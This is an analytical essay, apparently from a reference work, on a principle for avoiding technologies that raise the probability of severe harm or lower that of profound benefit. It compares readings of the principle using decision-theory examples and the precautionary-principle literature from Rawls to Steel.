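# The principle that a technology should be avoided when it would likely make severe harm more probable or profound benefit less probable

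## What the principle says and where its two conditions conflict

According to one principle, people should avoid developing or deploying a technology when it would likely make severe harm more probable (the harm condition) or profound benefit less probable (the benefit condition). An example of severe harm is a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity, and an example of profound benefit is a lasting end to poverty and most disease. The rule is related to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against a possible harm before anyone has proven it, though those rules usually include nothing like the benefit condition.

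The two-part wording has no known published source, and writers have mostly defended its parts separately. The closest match is Anders Sandberg's essay *Objectively evil technology*, which joins two criteria with an "or", but both concern harm, and the essay treats benefit only as a possible excuse for it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) pair the two sides in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, but they offer no test for technologies. They argue that people should seek events that greatly raise the expected value of the future, just as they should avoid events that destroy much of it. (Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.)

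### The wording, part by part

Most technologies have more than one use, and their effects depend on who uses them and why. Aircraft, for example, can carry passengers or bombs. In *Objectively evil technology*, Sandberg allows that a dangerous technology may be acceptable if its users are reliably responsible, and that an unacceptable one may become acceptable once a safeguard exists. The rule therefore makes most sense when applied to a technology released in a particular way at a particular time.

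Developing and deploying a technology are separate decisions, made with different information. Before a technology is in wide use, nobody can predict its effects well. Afterwards the effects are clear, but people depend on the technology and removing it is expensive. A developer who waits to be confident about the effects may be too late to act. Sandberg argues in his essay that building something whose bad effects nobody could have predicted is not immoral, though developers still have a duty to think hard about possible uses.

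The baseline for "more probable" and "less probable" is what would happen without the technology, not the present state of the world. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* gives the example of a sick child who gets only part of the dose of medicine she needs because the pharmacist was careless. She improves, so she is better off than before, but she is worse off than she would have been with the full dose. Only the second comparison explains why the error seems to harm her. Similarly, a technology that slowed the decline of a disease would lower the probability of benefit even while health improved every year.

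A baseline can also include harm. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines a new chemical for bleaching paper that is as cheap and effective as chlorine but whose byproducts nobody has tested. The chemical adds a risk compared with not bleaching at all. But mills would otherwise use chlorine, which produces the potent carcinogen dioxin, so replacing it with the new chemical probably removes a risk.

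The principle's probabilities are easy to misread because a technology can be evidence of a harm it does not cause. For example, countries tend to develop vaccines against diseases that threaten them, so news that a vaccine exists is some evidence that an outbreak is coming. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests, by her own account without a watertight argument, that "imaging" on an event gives the right probabilities for assessing its effect on expected value. Roughly, imaging moves the probability of each way the world might be to the most similar world in which the event occurs. This captures what the vaccine would change, whereas ordinary updating on the news would also include what the vaccine's existence reveals about the risk of an outbreak.

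"Likely" has no fixed meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the UN's climate panel, defines it as a probability of 66 to 100%. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for American intelligence analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines it as 55 to 80%. A claim with a 60% chance of being true is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret such words differently depending on the size of the consequences, which is a problem for a principle about severe harm.

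In the rule, "likely" applies to the claim that the technology changes a probability, not to the harm itself. Suppose excellent evidence shows that a technology would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The catastrophe is still very improbable, but the harm condition holds. If a catastrophe instead has an even chance of happening with or without the technology, the harm condition fails because the technology does not change the probability. Both guides separate confidence in a claim from the probability of an event. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues base confidence on the evidence and how far it agrees, and tell authors not to interpret it as a probability. When the direction of a change is clear but its size is not, as is often the case when judging a new technology,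 they advise authors to state their confidence and explain why they would not expect the opposite change.

The likely direction of a technology's effect can mislead, though, if the size of the effect is ignored. A technology might have a 70% chance of raising the probability of severe harm by 1 percentage point and a 30% chance of lowering it by 5. Read literally, the principle's harm condition is met, because the technology would likely raise the probability. But on average it would lower that probability by 0.8 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8). Anyone with estimates this good should use the average, so the word "likely" is useful mainly when only the direction is known.

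"Avoid" covers several kinds of technological restraint: delaying a technology, limiting its use, or giving it up. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, includes a similar demand in its principles for AI, which say that developers should stop when a technology poses an unacceptable risk, or at least wait until they are confident they can reduce or manage that risk. The choice between stopping and waiting matters for the benefit condition because a delay may preserve most of a benefit that a permanent ban would destroy.

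### Four cases and four readings

Each of the two probabilities can rise or fall, so there are four combinations to judge. The verdicts depend on how one takes the "or" in the rule, and on whether one keeps to it. There are four main readings:

- On the either-condition reading, one condition is enough to require avoidance, whatever the other says. This is the plainest reading of the words.
- On the both-conditions reading, the rule requires avoidance only when both conditions hold.
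- On the harm-first reading, the harm condition decides, and the benefit condition matters only when the risk of harm is equal or negligible.
- On the weighing reading, one multiplies the changes in the two probabilities by how bad and how good the outcomes are, and the sum decides.

| Effect against the baseline | Either-condition | Both-conditions | Harm-first | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
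| Harm up, benefit down | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Harm up, benefit up | Avoid | Avoidance not required | Avoid, unless the risk is negligible | Avoid if the added harm outweighs the added benefit |
| Harm down, benefit down | Avoid | Avoidance not required | Avoidance not required, unless the risk was negligible anyway | Avoid if the lost benefit outweighs the averted harm |
| Harm down, benefit up | Avoidance not required | Avoidance not required | Avoidance not required | Avoidance not required |

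The readings agree in the top and bottom rows, where we only need to rank the outcomes, not measure how bad the harm is or how good the benefit is. Machina explains in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that if shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones turns one gamble into another, the second "stochastically dominates" the first, and anyone who prefers better outcomes to worse will choose it. A technology that makes harm less probable and benefit more probable shifts probability this way relative to the baseline, and a technology with the reverse effects shifts it the other way.

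The dispute is therefore only about technologies that raise both probabilities or lower both. A real example of raising both is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator that some people feared had a very small probability of causing a global catastrophe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* grants that, besides promising an advance in basic science, the experiments had a small chance of leading to a discovery that would save many future lives or make them possible. That chance can be weighed against the small chance of catastrophe.

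It is harder to classify examples where severe harm and profound benefit both become less probable. *Objectively evil technology* mentions a global surveillance state, which might be a decent defence against people who develop dangerous biological or nanotechnological weapons, but would risk totalitarianism. If permanent totalitarianism counts as a severe harm in itself, the surveillance state replaces one risk of severe harm with another, and the total risk may rise or fall. If totalitarianism mainly prevents a flourishing future, the surveillance state makes both severe harm and profound benefit less probable.

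### Why a conflict needs a middling outcome

If exactly one of severe harm and profound benefit had to happen, their probabilities would add up to 100%, so a rise in one would mean a fall in the other. Every technology that changed these probabilities would be in the top or bottom row of the table, and the four readings would always give the same result. The two probabilities can rise together only if a middling outcome, neither severe harm nor profound benefit, becomes less likely, and they can fall together only if it becomes more likely.

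How far the two conditions can conflict therefore depends on how probable middling futures are. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a view it calls Dichotomy, which holds that the value of the future will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and that no action can move it to anything in between. One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would in time converge on a nearly ideal form. The paper finds this unconvincing because different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them well or badly, which could produce any fraction of the best possible result. It also argues that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect some middling futures, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a spread-out one gives some probability to the values in between. It allows an exception if the stakes are far higher when Dichotomy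 is true, but doubts that this applies. These seem good reasons to take middling futures seriously.

A broad definition of severe harm can also remove the middle ground between severe harm and profound benefit. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that if one measures the future against the most optimistic potential humanity could reach, then failing to bring about a great improvement is itself a catastrophe. A merely decent future then counts as a severe harm, so the two conditions can no longer conflict, but the rule also no longer distinguishes a decent future from extinction.

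Futures that contain both a severe harm and a profound benefit, such as a terrible war followed by a golden age, cause a different problem. If such a future counts as both, the two probabilities overlap and can rise together even if no middling outcome is possible. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, would count a mixed future as a disaster if it contains many horrible lives, whatever else it contains. Some rule like this is needed for the probabilities of severe harm, profound benefit and a middling outcome to add up to 100%.

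### An invented example

Suppose that without any new technology there is a 10% chance of severe harm, a 20% chance of profound benefit and a 70% chance of neither. Technology A raises the probabilities of both severe harm and profound benefit, and technology B lowers both. Profound benefit has a value of 1, and an outcome with neither has a value of 0. Severe harm is *r* times as bad as profound benefit is good, so its value is −*r*. The last three columns give the change in expected value from the baseline for three values of *r*.

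| | Severe harm | Profound benefit | Neither | *r* = 1 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technology A | 15% | 60% | 25% | +0.35 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Technology B | 2% | 5% | 93% | −0.07 | +0.17 | +0.65 |

Technology A raises the probability of profound benefit by 40 percentage points and of severe harm by 5. The change in expected value is 0.40 − 0.05*r*, which is positive when *r* is below 8. Technology B lowers the probability of severe harm by 8 points and of profound benefit by 15. Its change is 0.08*r* − 0.15, which is positive when *r* is above 1.875. Both technologies are therefore worth having when *r* is between 1.875 and 8. If only one can go ahead, A is better when *r* is below about 4.2, and B is better above that.

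At a ratio of 4, the weighing reading permits both technologies, and the either-condition reading forbids both. The harm-first reading forbids A and permits B, and it would do the same at a ratio of 1, where A is a large gain and B a small loss. The both-conditions reading permits both technologies at any ratio. It would permit A even if the harm were a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good, when the loss from A would be about fifty times the value of the benefit.

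Machina represents the same arithmetic in a diagram, with the probability of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best on the vertical axis. Every possible gamble over the three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the middling outcome takes the remaining probability. Gambles of equal expected utility (expected value with outcomes scored by how much the chooser cares about them) lie on parallel straight lines. Their slope is [U2 − U1] / [U3 − U2], where U1, U2 and U3 are the scores of the worst, middling and best outcomes, so it is the drop from middling to harm divided by the climb from middling to benefit. The line from the baseline to technology A has a slope of 8, and the line from the baseline to technology B has a slope of 1.875. The verdict on each technology flips when the equal-utility lines have the same slope as that technology's line.

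Under the formula, the verdict also depends on the value of the middling outcome. Suppose the harm stays at −4 and the benefit at 1, but the middling future is worth 0.5 because most people's lives in it are rather good. The drop is now 4.5 and the climb 0.5, a ratio of 9, and technology A fails. Two people who agree on every probability and on the values of extinction and utopia can still disagree about A because one of them values the middling future more highly.

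### What divides the readings

The principle's grammar supports the either-condition reading, but little else does. Refusing a technology also has effects, so the same test can be applied to refusal. With the technology's arrival as the baseline, refusing A lowers the chance of profound benefit from 60% to 20%, and refusing B raises the chance of severe harm from 2% to 10%. In each case, having the technology and refusing it both fail the test. The reading gives usable advice only if there is an independent reason to treat the world without the technology as the default.

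The both-conditions reading avoids this trap by leaving the contested cases undecided. It rules out only technologies that everyone who ranks the outcomes the same way would reject, and applying it requires no view about how much worse one outcome is than another. It works as a minimum standard but cannot be the whole of a policy, as technology A shows at a ratio of a thousand.

People defend the harm-first reading for two different reasons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) holds that the benefits of AI could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, such as an existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) under 0.001% per century. It argues that extinction is forever, whereas delay only postpones the gains. Accelerationists say that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, but the paper replies that it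 could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct. This argument weighs harm against benefit, so it supports a harm-first rule only where the harm is that large and the benefit will wait. If delay put the benefit at serious risk, the same reasoning could favor going ahead.

Knutsson argues from the ethics of imposing risk on others. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent so that someone else can gain a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. A driver may speed a little, at slight risk to pedestrians, to save a passenger from chronic pain, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. He concludes from this and related considerations that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally not raise the risk of severe ill-being on a large scale. The argument would hold even if the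 expected benefits outweighed the expected harms. But it covers only part of the harm-first reading, because many profound benefits are not pure in his sense. Ending most disease would remove a great deal of suffering, and his hospital example permits some risk for that kind of purpose.

Critics could also object that few activities would meet a strict limit on added risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the objection that its own stringent criteria, if taken seriously, would stop many human activities besides collider experiments. It answers that nobody should reject a cautious policy because of speculation about its consequences, and that the policy would need reconsidering if it proved impossible to apply consistently. This answer is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how many activities would pass.

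For Tomasik, the cure for one-sided burdens of proof is to estimate probabilities and weigh. He imagines two new pesticides, each with one preliminary study behind it, one of which looks very likely to cause cancer while the other shows no sign of it. A rule that assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise treats them alike. Saying that one has a 0.9 chance of being carcinogenic and the other 0.4 is rough, but less arbitrary than giving both a 1. He does not expect weighing to favour haste. Molecular nanotechnology, if it works, will be available for billions of years, so going slowly costs little, and a mistake might cause suffering indefinitely. (He limits this advice where less scrupulous developers might get ahead.)

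Weighing requires the ratio of harm to benefit to stay the same whatever the starting point. Technology A's limit of 8 would be the same if the baseline risk of harm were 30% instead of 10%, because only the changes enter the sum. People's actual choices do not follow this pattern. EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis*, part of an online economics handbook, describes the best-known example, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the chance of $5 million means giving up 11 percentage points of probability on $1 million for 10 points on $5 million and 1 point on nothing. Most people refuse this exchange when they are certain of $1 million but accept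 it when they will probably get nothing anyway. If that attitude is a mistake, the ratio should stay fixed. If it is reasonable, a society in good shape may rightly refuse a technology that a society already in danger should accept, even if the technology would change the probabilities by the same amounts in both.

All four readings have another weakness, even in the rows of the table where they agree. They depend only on how probable the outcomes are and treat the value of each outcome as fixed. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but its authoritarian control would make every future period 5% less valuable. If a future with 95% of its original value still counts as a profound benefit, the world government makes severe harm less probable and, by improving the odds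 of survival, profound benefit more probable. No reading would then rule it out. Yet its expected value is lower, because it guarantees 95% of the original future's value, while going without it gives a 99% chance of the full value.

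## Rules that put avoiding harm first, 1971 to 2014

The arguments for the harm condition are older than those for the benefit condition. Most come from rules about justice, pollution or human survival that give little or no weight to benefits. The rules differ in how much evidence they require and how they treat the downsides of caution, and some support the harm condition much better than others.

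### Choosing by the worst outcome

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it. He argued that they would have good reason to use maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To use maximin, people only need to rank the outcomes, without knowing how probable they are or how much better one is than another.

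Maximin is poor general advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, depending on how things turn out. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

Maximin also differs from the harm condition more than it seems to, because it compares worst outcomes and not their probabilities. In the invented example of technologies A and B, the worst outcome is severe harm with either technology or with neither, so maximin ranks the three options equally. A stricter rule, which Peterson proposed in 2003, removes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. It would remove all three, leaving no option to choose. Worst-case rules therefore favor avoiding a technology only if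 the world without it has no risk of equally severe harm, but the world already faces such risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. For each way the world might turn out, one works out how far each option falls short of the best one, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson (1997) compared the two rules using the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or fail. He counted the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals that drink the treated water as −5.

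| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, while minimax regret favours adding the iron. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret as a form of precaution, partly because it counts forgone benefits. Hansson preferred maximin because he thought taking precautions means avoiding the worst case. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), points out that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other.

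In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that technology had extended the reach of human action so far that ethics now had to cover its distant effects, including whether humanity would survive. Because nobody can predict such effects reliably, he thought people should pay more heed to the "prophecy of doom" than to the "prophecy of bliss". Turner and Hartzell (2004), who quote these phrases in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, complain that he never explained how much more heed the prophecy of doom should get.

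Jonas's rule would give "likely" two meanings in the principle. Weak evidence of added risk would meet the harm condition, but a forecast of profound benefit would need strong evidence to count. Harris and Holm (2002) objected that discounting the evidence on one side distorts people's beliefs in the long run. Defenders reply that regulators and scientists have different aims. Scientists mainly guard against false positives, such as announcing a link between a chemical and a disease when there is none. A regulator who wrongly treats a chemical as safe may do more damage than one who wrongly treats it as dangerous, so regulators have reason to accept more false alarms.

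This reply is convincing when a false alarm does little harm. But if heeding a false alarm means humanity forgoes a lasting end to most disease, that error may be about as bad as ignoring a true warning, and unequal standards of evidence would then need some other defence. When the threat is extinction, ignoring a true warning is probably still the worse error, and Jonas cared most about these cases.

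### Rio and Wingspread

Precaution entered international environmental agreements in the 1980s, and two later wordings dominate the debate. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

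The other wording comes from a January 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) contains the group's statement and a commentary. The statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and requires a democratic process that examines all the alternatives, "including no action".

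| | Rio | Wingspread | Harm condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Severe harm |
| Evidence | Less than full certainty | Some causes and effects may be unproven | The technology would likely raise the probability |
| Response | Do not postpone measures because of uncertainty | Take precautionary measures | Avoid the technology |
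| Cost of caution | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the benefit condition covers lost benefits |

Rio is easy to satisfy. Turner and Hartzell, following Cranor, note that people who take no precautions comply with it if they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their excuse. Wingspread is hard to satisfy because it puts no upper limit on precaution, and one can nearly always think of another safety measure. Turner and Hartzell consider adding that measures must be cost-effective, but judging cost-effectiveness requires the kind of economic analysis that many supporters wanted precaution to replace.

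The harm condition requires more evidence than either wording does, and more severe harm than Wingspread does. But its response is stricter, because it calls for avoiding the technology, which is only one of many possible precautions.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers who bear the burden of proof would only have to meet some set standard of proof. Critics have taken the burden to mean proving a technology absolutely safe, which would stop nearly everything, and the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. The commentary by Raffensperger and colleagues is even more permissive. A proponent would have to show that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. The word "necessary" means that benefits count, because a risky technology could pass if people badly needed what it did and nothing else could do it.

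The same commentary describes a law that put this into practice. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, firms that use large amounts of any of about 900 chemicals must look for ways to use less and report on their progress, but they don't have to adopt any particular alternative. Between 1990 and 1995, companies in the state cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds, their chemical waste by 30% and their chemical use by 20%, and the programme saved industry about $15 million. These figures only compare earlier years with later ones, so some of the fall might have happened without the law. Still, they suggest that precaution can be cheap when a substitute does the same job. The benefit condition matters mainly when the benefit depends on the risky technology itself.

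### Manson's three parts

In 2002, Neil Manson argued that all versions of the precautionary principle have the same structure. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what they should do if both conditions hold.

The principle about technologies consists of two such rules joined by "or". The first rule's damage condition is a higher probability of severe harm, and the second's is a lower probability of profound benefit, which is not a damage condition in Rio, Wingspread or any of the older rules. Both rules have the same knowledge condition ("likely") and remedy ("avoid"). Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less probable, making it smaller, and preparing to repair it afterwards. The principle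 includes only the first, though restricting a technology's use might achieve the second or third while losing fewer of its benefits.

They also find a problem in Wingspread that the principle shares. Wingspread covers harm to human health or the environment, and protecting one can conflict with protecting the other. Genetically modified crops, for instance, might reduce hunger while putting ecosystems at risk. Turner and Hartzell suggest that people may have to decide which aim matters more. The harm-first reading reflects a similar decision, that avoiding severe harm matters more than gaining profound benefit.

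Manson mainly criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. A standard reply is that some other god might punish people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, Manson argued, any remedy might itself lead to catastrophe. Restricting fossil fuels, for example, might cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. The catastrophe principle therefore rules out both using the fuels and restricting them.

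The word "likely" answers this objection to the harm condition by ruling out far-fetched stories on either side. But Turner and Hartzell observe that the more evidence a rule requires, the less it applies to cases of scientific uncertainty, which are exactly the cases people wanted precautionary rules for. A developer with a completely new technology could truthfully report that nobody knows whether it would likely raise the probability of severe harm, and the harm condition would not apply.

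### Gardiner's conditions and profound benefit

Stephen Gardiner (2006) thought maximin was reasonable when four conditions hold. He took the first three from Rawls and added the last himself:

- People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
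- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

He argued that this restricted rule fits ordinary cases such as buying insurance, as well as the debate over climate change, where people disagree mostly about whether the rule's conditions hold.

A technology that could bring profound benefit seems to fail the second condition by definition. If people cared little about a lasting end to poverty and most disease, nobody would call it a profound benefit. There are still a few ways to argue that the condition could hold.

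One interpretation of the condition, given in Aldred (2013), is that the harm is so bad that no gain could make up for it. A threat of extinction might qualify. But the condition is then about the harm, and people could meet it even if they valued the gain enormously. This interpretation also assumes what the harm-first reading needs to prove.

Another is to say that the same benefit will arrive later by a safer route, so refusing the technology only delays it. This is the most plausible way to meet the condition, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* relies on a similar point about delay. But if the benefit will almost certainly come anyway, the technology barely raises its probability above the baseline. The two conditions of the principle then hardly conflict, so maximin isn't needed to decide between them.

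One could also say that life at the guaranteed minimum is good enough. Rawls made a similar assumption about people choosing the rules of their society. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that Rawls treated a person's life-plan as made up of smaller plans, which people fulfil separately. Such a plan isn't all-or-nothing, so there is no obvious point at which further gains stop mattering. The assumption is even harder to accept for someone dying of a disease the technology might cure. If the world without the technology already has a 10% chance of severe harm, refusing it doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum.

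When Gardiner's conditions do hold, maximin may add little, because other rules can lead to the same choice. Suppose that refusing a technology guarantees a value of 0, while developing it leads to either a harm of −*r* or a gain of *g*, with unknown probabilities. Under maximin, refusing is better whatever *r* and *g* are. Under minimax regret, refusing is better when *r* is larger than *g*, because developing could bring a regret of *r* and refusing a regret of *g*. If the two outcomes are treated as equally likely, developing has an expected value of (*g* − *r*)/2, so refusing is again better when *r* is larger than *g*. All three rules therefore favor refusing when *g* is tiny, as Gardiner's second condition requires, but only maximin favors it when *g* is larger than *r*.

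Bognar (2011) concluded that expected value with equal probabilities can replace Gardiner's rule. Others reply that treating unknown probabilities as equal creates an illusion of control. Steel accepts that Gardiner's rule is coherent but finds it nearly trivial, because its conditions make the decision easy. The rule offers little guidance once those conditions are relaxed and the trade-offs are hard. A technology that might bring profound benefit is such a case, with a large *g*.

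*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case that don't depend on the potential gains being small. People may be averse to ambiguity, so that when they cannot give sharp probabilities, they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Or they may be averse to risk, and give more attention to the worse scenarios. Risk aversion is the better support for a harm condition that applies when people know whether a technology would raise or lower the probability of harm, because it keeps its force as evidence about the technology improves, while ambiguity aversion does not.

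### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein turned the problem of risky precautions into the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that its strong versions are paralysing because they forbid "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Every option in the relevant cases creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against risky options excludes them all. He considers weak versions such as Rio's coherent but trivial, since hardly anyone thinks a precaution requires absolute proof.

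The harm condition on its own survives this objection. If developing a technology raises the total probability of severe harm compared with the baseline, refusing it must lower that total, so the condition can't rule out both. The same is true of the benefit condition on its own. The paralysis comes from joining them with "or". Technology A raises both probabilities, so under the either-condition reading, developing it fails because severe harm becomes more probable, and refusing it fails because profound benefit becomes less probable.

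The harm condition can also lead back to paralysis if people count each harm separately. Munthe, in *The Price of Precaution*, says that the reason for precaution "cuts both ways", because humanity may need technologies such as geoengineering, synthetic biology and AI to prevent other extreme risks. If a climate catastrophe and a geoengineering accident count as separate severe harms, using geoengineering makes the accident more probable, and forgoing it makes the catastrophe more probable. Only an estimate of the total risk shows which option is safer, and if the two harms are not equally severe, that estimate requires a judgment about how bad each one is.

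Alan Randall (2011) answered that Sunstein attacks a principle few people hold. He said the paralysis argument assumes that any risk triggers precaution and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Past cases suggest these risks are not equal. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, describes how continual delays in responding to early warnings led to serious and lasting harm. Steel also examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. He found that many involved no regulation, and that most of the others involved limited, easily reversed rules with few bad effects, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin.

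This record is good evidence that regulators have more often been too slow than too strict. But it mostly concerns pollutants and products whose loss would have done modest harm. It provides little evidence about how often caution has prevented a profound benefit. Such losses would be hard to find, because no one can identify the people who would have benefited.

### Steel's reply and the status of refusal

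Steel thinks most earlier replies to the paralysis objection fail. One was to ignore risks below some threshold of evidence, which doesn't help when the precaution's own risks are above the threshold too. Another was to judge a precaution only against the danger it addresses. On that view, giving antibiotics before surgery would count as cautious because it prevents infection, even if it also breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to disregard a plausible and serious side effect when making a decision.

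His own reply relies on proportionality, the idea that the strength of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. This has two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To find a usable version, one first sets a safety target and then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that makes the rule consistent. He adds that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction against serious threats.

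Refusing technology A passes the consistency test under the harm condition alone, because refusing it lowers the probability of severe harm, but fails if the rule also applies the benefit condition to refusals. Raising the standard of evidence can sometimes restore consistency. Suppose experts are 90% confident that A would raise the probability of severe harm and 70% confident that it would raise the probability of profound benefit. If "likely" means at least 66%, the combined rule forbids both developing A and refusing it, but if it means at least 80%, the rule forbids only developing A. If the two confidence levels were swapped, the rule with the 80% threshold would forbid only refusing A.

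This removes the contradiction, but the result depends on which effect has better evidence, not on which matters more. A raises the probability of profound benefit far more than that of severe harm, but the sizes of these changes don't affect the test result. Efficiency makes costs relevant again, but only for choosing among precautions that have already passed. In that respect, Steel's approach resembles the harm-first reading. It would favour a delay or a limit on use over a ban if each met the safety target, which would often preserve much of the benefit.

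A simpler way to avoid the contradiction is to read the principle literally. It tells people to avoid technologies, and a refusal to develop one is not a technology, so the principle never applies to refusals. But this reading needs a separate argument for treating refusing differently from developing, because nothing in the wording justifies exempting a refusal that deprives someone of a profound benefit.

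One such argument is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel replies that this can't justify regulation, because a government causes any harm its regulations do, while its reason for regulating is a duty to protect people. This seems to me a fair point about bans, but it doesn't apply to a company or laboratory that decides not to build something, because a developer who refrains causes nothing in the ordinary sense. The argument therefore gives developers more reason than regulators to put avoiding harm ahead of doing good.

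Another argument for refusing a technology is based on reversibility. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice can't be undone and people expect to learn more later, the reversible option has extra value because it keeps other options open. People who leave a rainforest standing can still clear it next year, but they can't easily restore it afterwards. Similarly, people can usually develop a technology later if they refuse it now, but they may be unable to recall an organism or a published design. This is a good reason to favour refusal even without treating harms as worse than lost benefits, but it depends on the case. Chisholm and Clarke point out that inaction can be irreversible too, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Refusing a technology that would remove them could also close off options.

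Munthe's argument concerns harms and benefits rather than actions and refusals. He holds that a harm always matters at least as much as a benefit of the same size, and he is willing to give up some benefit to avoid harm. He thinks the risks of other options become harder to justify when one option already offers an acceptable mix of risks and possible benefits. This would support refusing a risky technology when life without it is acceptable, but it could support developing the technology when life without it is very bad or very dangerous.

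### Foreseeing effects while change is still easy

All these rules depend on what people can know when they decide. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma: people can easily change a technology only while it is too new for them to foresee its effects.

This makes the word "likely" hard to apply. Early on, when a technology is easy to avoid, the evidence will seldom show that it would likely make severe harm more probable. Later, the evidence may be strong enough, but avoiding the technology then means removing something that many people rely on. For example, Raffensperger and colleagues note that many smokers had died of lung cancer before scientists conclusively demonstrated the link, although strong suspicions had already led others to quit. The benefit condition has the same difficulty, because the profound benefits of a new technology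 are as hard to foresee as its harms.

A technology can be widely used without anyone learning much about its effects. Tickner cites a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, which found that 71% of about 3,000 high-priority chemicals in large-scale production lacked even minimal screening data. Whoever bears the burden of proof has a reason to do the research, so the choice of who bears it affects how much evidence there will be. If a technology is allowed until someone shows that it is likely to cause harm, its developer may prefer not to study its effects.

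One response is to require less evidence for restricting a technology while it is new, and more later. A temporary pause, like the one biologists placed on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, would then need less support than a permanent ban. Randall similarly wanted precautions that produce evidence as well as protection, and he would accept a lower standard of proof for a measure that people would probably learn from.

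Collingridge recommended trial and error. He wanted decisions to stay decentralised, technologies to stay flexible, and changes to be small enough that people could learn from mistakes before they became serious. This replaces "avoid" with a requirement to develop a technology in reversible steps. It suits harms that are local or build up slowly, but is much less useful against a harm that a single release could cause, such as an engineered pandemic, where a developer would need good evidence before the first trial.

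## Counting the benefits lost by refusal, 2000 to 2005

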